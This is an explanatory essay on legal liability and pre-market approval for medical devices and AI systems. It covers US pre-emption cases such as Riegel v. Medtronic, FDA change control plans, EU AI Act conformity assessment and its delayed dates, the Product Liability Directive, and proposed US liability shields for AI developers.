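The maker of a new high-risk device, such as a heart valve, may need premarket approval, which requires giving the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. But many companies can use a less demanding route, 510(k) clearance, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) puts the average review at 1,200 hours for approval and 20 hours for clearance, but those figures come from a 1987 congressional hearing and may not describe reviews today.

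Lora Lohr had a pacemaker with a Medtronic lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in November 1982, less than two months after Medtronic applied, and had warned that clearance was not an endorsement of its safety. In 1990 the pacemaker failed, probably because of a defect in the lead, and Lohr needed emergency surgery. The Supreme Court let her sue Medtronic. The FDA had checked only that the lead resembled older ones, so it had set no safety requirements for the lead that a state court might contradict.

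Charles Riegel's case ended differently because the FDA had fully approved the Medtronic catheter that burst in his artery in 1996. Under the 1976 law, a state's safety requirements for a device cannot be "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval creates federal requirements, because the company must then make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The Court also held that a state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products count as requirements, so the law blocked Riegel's claims. The blocked negligence claims concerned design, testing, manufacturing and labelling, among other things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

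Pre-emption ends a case regardless of its merits. Riegel might have lost even without it, because his doctor had used the catheter in the kind of artery the label warned against and had inflated it beyond its rated pressure.

Justice Antonin Scalia's main practical argument was that juries see the people a device injures but not the people it saves. Suppose an approved heart device saves 100 of every 1,000 patients and kills 5, while a gentler design would save 90 and kill 1. The approved device saves six more lives on balance. A jury would hear from the family of one of the five and might conclude that the company should have used the gentler design.

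A patient can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules, for example by making the device differently from the approved design. Such a claim "parallels" federal law instead of adding to it. As Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in her dissent, this does not help someone injured by a device that met every FDA requirement and was still unsafe. The FDA can order a recall, a repair or a refund, but the 1976 law created no federal compensation for the injury.

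### AI devices and planned changes

Few AI devices have this protection. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of which analyse medical images. About 97% of the listed devices had taken the 510(k) route, so *Lohr* leaves patients free to sue over most of them, although a patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury.

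A machine-learning model is also easier to change than a catheter, and its maker may want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance, for both approved and cleared devices. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

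For example, a company might sell a model that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the model still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the healthy ones. The company could not release a version that found only 94% of strokes. A version that looked for tumours would need a new application.

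Without these plans, a company might leave a known fault in place to avoid reapplying for an update. But the plans also make pre-emption harder to justify. *Riegel* relied on the FDA having examined the device in almost exactly the form that reached patients. Under a change plan, the version of the model that injured someone may be one that no FDA reviewer has seen. The company would argue that the FDA had approved the plan, and the patient would have to show that the company had departed from it. The Supreme Court has not yet decided a case like this.

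### When an approved device failed

The Sprint Fidelis, another Medtronic lead, shows what patients can lose. It connected the heart to an implanted defibrillator, which delivers a shock when the heartbeat becomes dangerous. In 2004 the FDA approved it as a change to an already approved device, without requiring a clinical trial of the new design. The thin wire proved prone to fracture, which could cause painful, needless shocks or prevent needed ones. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide.

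A federal judge dismissed the patients' combined lawsuits in January 2009 because of *Riegel*, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2010. Both Lohr and these patients blamed a faulty Medtronic lead for their injuries, but only Lohr's claim could proceed, because the FDA had examined her lead less thoroughly. Medtronic did agree to pay up to $268 million to settle the Sprint Fidelis claims, but the patients had to negotiate with a company that had already won in the lower court.

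A patient also cannot avoid pre-emption by arguing that the company misled the FDA. The Supreme Court blocked such claims in 2001, reasoning that policing fraud against the FDA is the agency's job. This gap is serious because approval depends heavily on evidence from the manufacturer. A company could leave an awkward result out of its application, just as the officials who planned Robodebt left averaging out of their Cabinet proposal.

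### The case for pre-emption

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) offer the best economic argument for letting approval limit liability. They argue that courts make mistakes and that fear of those mistakes can keep useful products off the market, a problem Shavell leaves out of his case for using regulation and lawsuits together.

In their model, an activity is worth b to society before any accidents, but the firm captures only b − e, because some of the benefit goes to other people. The firm also expects to pay L in damages, and it may spend c on precautions. It goes ahead only if

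b − e − c − L

is greater than zero, with c left out if it takes no precautions. Some firms have safe designs, for which extra precautions would achieve nothing, but a court may wrongly decide after an accident that such a firm should have taken them.

Suppose a device would bring patients and the company $10 million in benefits, of which the company would keep $800,000. The design is safe, but there is still a 5% chance of an accident that does $60 million of harm and, if one happens, a 30% chance that a court would wrongly blame the company. The company's expected damages are 5% × 30% × $60 million, or $900,000. That is more than the $800,000 it would keep, so it abandons the device. Society loses $7 million, the $10 million benefit minus $3 million in expected harm. If a regulator could identify the design as safe and exempt the company from damages, patients would get the device.

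The argument justifies full pre-emption only in some cases. A full exemption from liability is best if regulators never mistake an unsafe design for a safe one, or if the unsafe product would still do more good than harm without precautions. Otherwise, approval should only reduce the damages, so that the threat of a lawsuit still discourages some of the unsafe products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full pre-emption might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aircraft.

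American law doesn't follow this pattern. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that FDA approval does not generally block claims over a drug's warnings, although Justice Ginsburg considered drug approval at least as rigorous as device approval. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority in the device case because of the law's wording, found no sign that Congress had weighed lost innovation against injuries when it passed that law in 1976.

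The main objection is that approval comes before most of the evidence. If a device seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. If doctors then implant it in 200,000 people, about 200 will suffer that harm. Ginsburg quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who warned that even thorough regulation may miss problems that appear only with use. She also noted that the *Riegel* ruling did not address defects that come to light only after approval. It would have been sensible to exempt those defects from the ruling, because by the time they reach court, the court may know something that the FDA did not.

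The model also totals gains and losses without accounting for how they are distributed. Sprint Fidelis patients bore the losses of a system that may have brought other people better devices. The United States treats people injured by childhood vaccines more fairly. It limits their lawsuits but pays those with recognised injuries from a fund, without requiring them to prove fault. There is no such fund for patients injured by medical devices.

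The argument for a liability shield is even weaker for most of the systems in the earlier cases. It depends on fear of lawsuits holding back something valuable, but the Australian government had plenty of reason to go ahead with Robodebt because of the savings it expected.

### What the AI Act requires before launch

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These are either AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or AI for listed uses, including hiring, education, policing, immigration and decisions about public benefits. Workday's hiring software and Amsterdam's welfare model would probably both fall in the second group.

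The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Leah's end-date rule, Robodebt's averaging and the Universal Credit calculator would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although they could do as much harm as many of the systems it covers.

The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must identify and reduce the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use. It must also test the system before launch against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. Amsterdam had no clear threshold of this kind when it had to decide whether its pilot had failed. But the provider chooses the threshold, so even a careless company could pass its own test.

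The provider also needs suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system. The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider carries out alone for most of the listed uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out the steps. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

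Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception to self-assessment among the listed uses. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise, an independent assessor has to examine the system, or a public regulator if the police or an immigration authority will use it. AI in a medical device goes through the existing procedure for the device, which often involves an outside assessor.

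Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must be able to justify it but usually needs nobody's permission to launch it. This falls well short of the "unlawfulness by default" that Malgieri and Pasquale proposed. Self-assessment costs less than licensing and gives the work to those who know the system best, but it shares a weakness with Canada's scoring system: the file may go unread outside the company until something goes wrong. The European Commission can require outside assessment for more of the listed uses, and it should start with systems that can cut off someone's income.

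### The user's own assessment

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, may also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some others such as banks and insurers. It generally does not apply to a private employer that buys hiring software.

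A benefits agency, for example, would have to describe when and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would send the results to the regulator but would not have to wait for approval. Amsterdam had developed its own model, so it would have done both this assessment and the conformity assessment itself.

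The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) let deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, though such an assessment may contain little about whether a system pays people correctly. The amendments also let more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only when other data will not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. South Wales Police could have used a similar provision to test its cameras, but the new one permits these extra tests without requiring them.

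### Changes, complaints and explanations

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", such as giving the system a new purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American change plans, except that the FDA reviews those plans, whereas most providers of the AI Act's listed systems approve their own.

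After launch, the provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs and report serious incidents to the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission was going to set a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, but under the amendments it will publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

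Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator. The provision, reproduced in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires the regulator to take complaints into account in its supervision but does not promise the complainant a ruling or money. Such a complaint is more like McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarm than an appeal, because it alerts the regulator to a possible violation and has an effect only if somebody responds.

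For most kinds of listed high-risk system, people also have a right to an explanation if a decision based on the system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). A rejected applicant could learn that software had scored her and that a gap in her employment counted against her, but not whether the software rejected women with such gaps more often than men. Stewart's cases suggest that an explanation is little help in a dispute without evidence to check it.

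Another provision may do more to expose systemic errors. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the regulator for documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and the regulator must get them from the company if necessary. An equality body could use one hiring system's test results to help everyone who had applied through it, without any of them having to prove a case first.

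### Which dates apply now

The high-risk requirements for the listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The amendments, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
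| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The delay covers the rules on what counts as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the fundamental rights assessment. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the rest of the Act still became generally applicable in August 2026. The rights to complain and to an explanation are not among the postponed provisions, so a person can already complain about, for example, a prohibited use of AI. The right to an explanation is harder to use because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. A company could reasonably argue that it owes no explanation under the Act until December 2027.

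The EU AI Act treats older systems more leniently. If a private company puts a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply only if it later makes a significant change to the design. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. A system launched in November 2027 could stay in use for years without meeting requirements that apply to an identical one launched a month or two later. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful at launch, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements large enough to end it. A final compliance deadline for private systems, like the one for public authorities, would have fixed this.

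### Who can get compensation in Europe

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

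A new Product Liability Directive remains in place, and EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly treats software as a product, whether based on fixed rules or machine learning, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

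An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose software in an insulin pump gives a man too much insulin. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the pump failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

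The court can also presume a defect, causation or both if the man shows that his account is likely and the technology is so complicated that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

In Europe, advance requirements can therefore help an injured person win a claim. If a manufacturer skips a safety test that the AI Act requires, a court may presume that its product was defective. The files the manufacturer kept for the conformity assessment may also become evidence. Passing the assessment may help the manufacturer defend itself, but it does not end the case. Manufacturers still face some of the pressure that pre-emption removes, but they also face the uncertainty that worried Schwartzstein and Shleifer.

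However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The Dutch parents who lost a year's childcare benefit could not use it to recover the money, nor could a worker rejected by hiring software because of her age. Even someone who became ill after a wrongful debt notice would have difficulty claiming, because the directive applies to manufacturers and other businesses that supply a product, not to a public agency that uses it to make a bad decision.

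Those people must rely on data protection law, equality law, appeals and national rules on fault. The withdrawn directive could have made some of their claims easier to prove, particularly in discrimination cases. Its withdrawal left the biggest gap for the people most often involved in disputes about automated decisions.

### Shields for American AI developers

Some American legislators want to give AI developers protection closer to what *Riegel* gives medical device makers. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have had the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version let certified developers use their certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

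In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes that happen when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's abilities, limits and intended behaviour and keep it up to date, but would not need certification. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

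Both proposals offer developers a lot of protection from liability for much less scrutiny than a device gets before approval. Private certifiers might know more about AI than a government department, but if developers could choose and pay them, a strict certifier would risk losing customers. Publishing a model's known limits helps a doctor use it sensibly but doesn't show that anyone has tested whether the model is safe. On Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning, a full exemption makes sense only if the check is very reliable or the product would do more good than harm even when the check fails. A lower cap on damages for developers that pass a demanding independent test would be easier to defend.

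The RISE Act would also leave professionals responsible for their own mistakes, so people may end up suing a professional over an error that began with the developer. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug for infants, and doctors in 200 hospitals follow it. Each family could sue its own doctor, who might argue that relying on the model was reasonable. No family could sue the developer for a merely careless error, although only the developer could correct the dose for all 200 hospitals at once.
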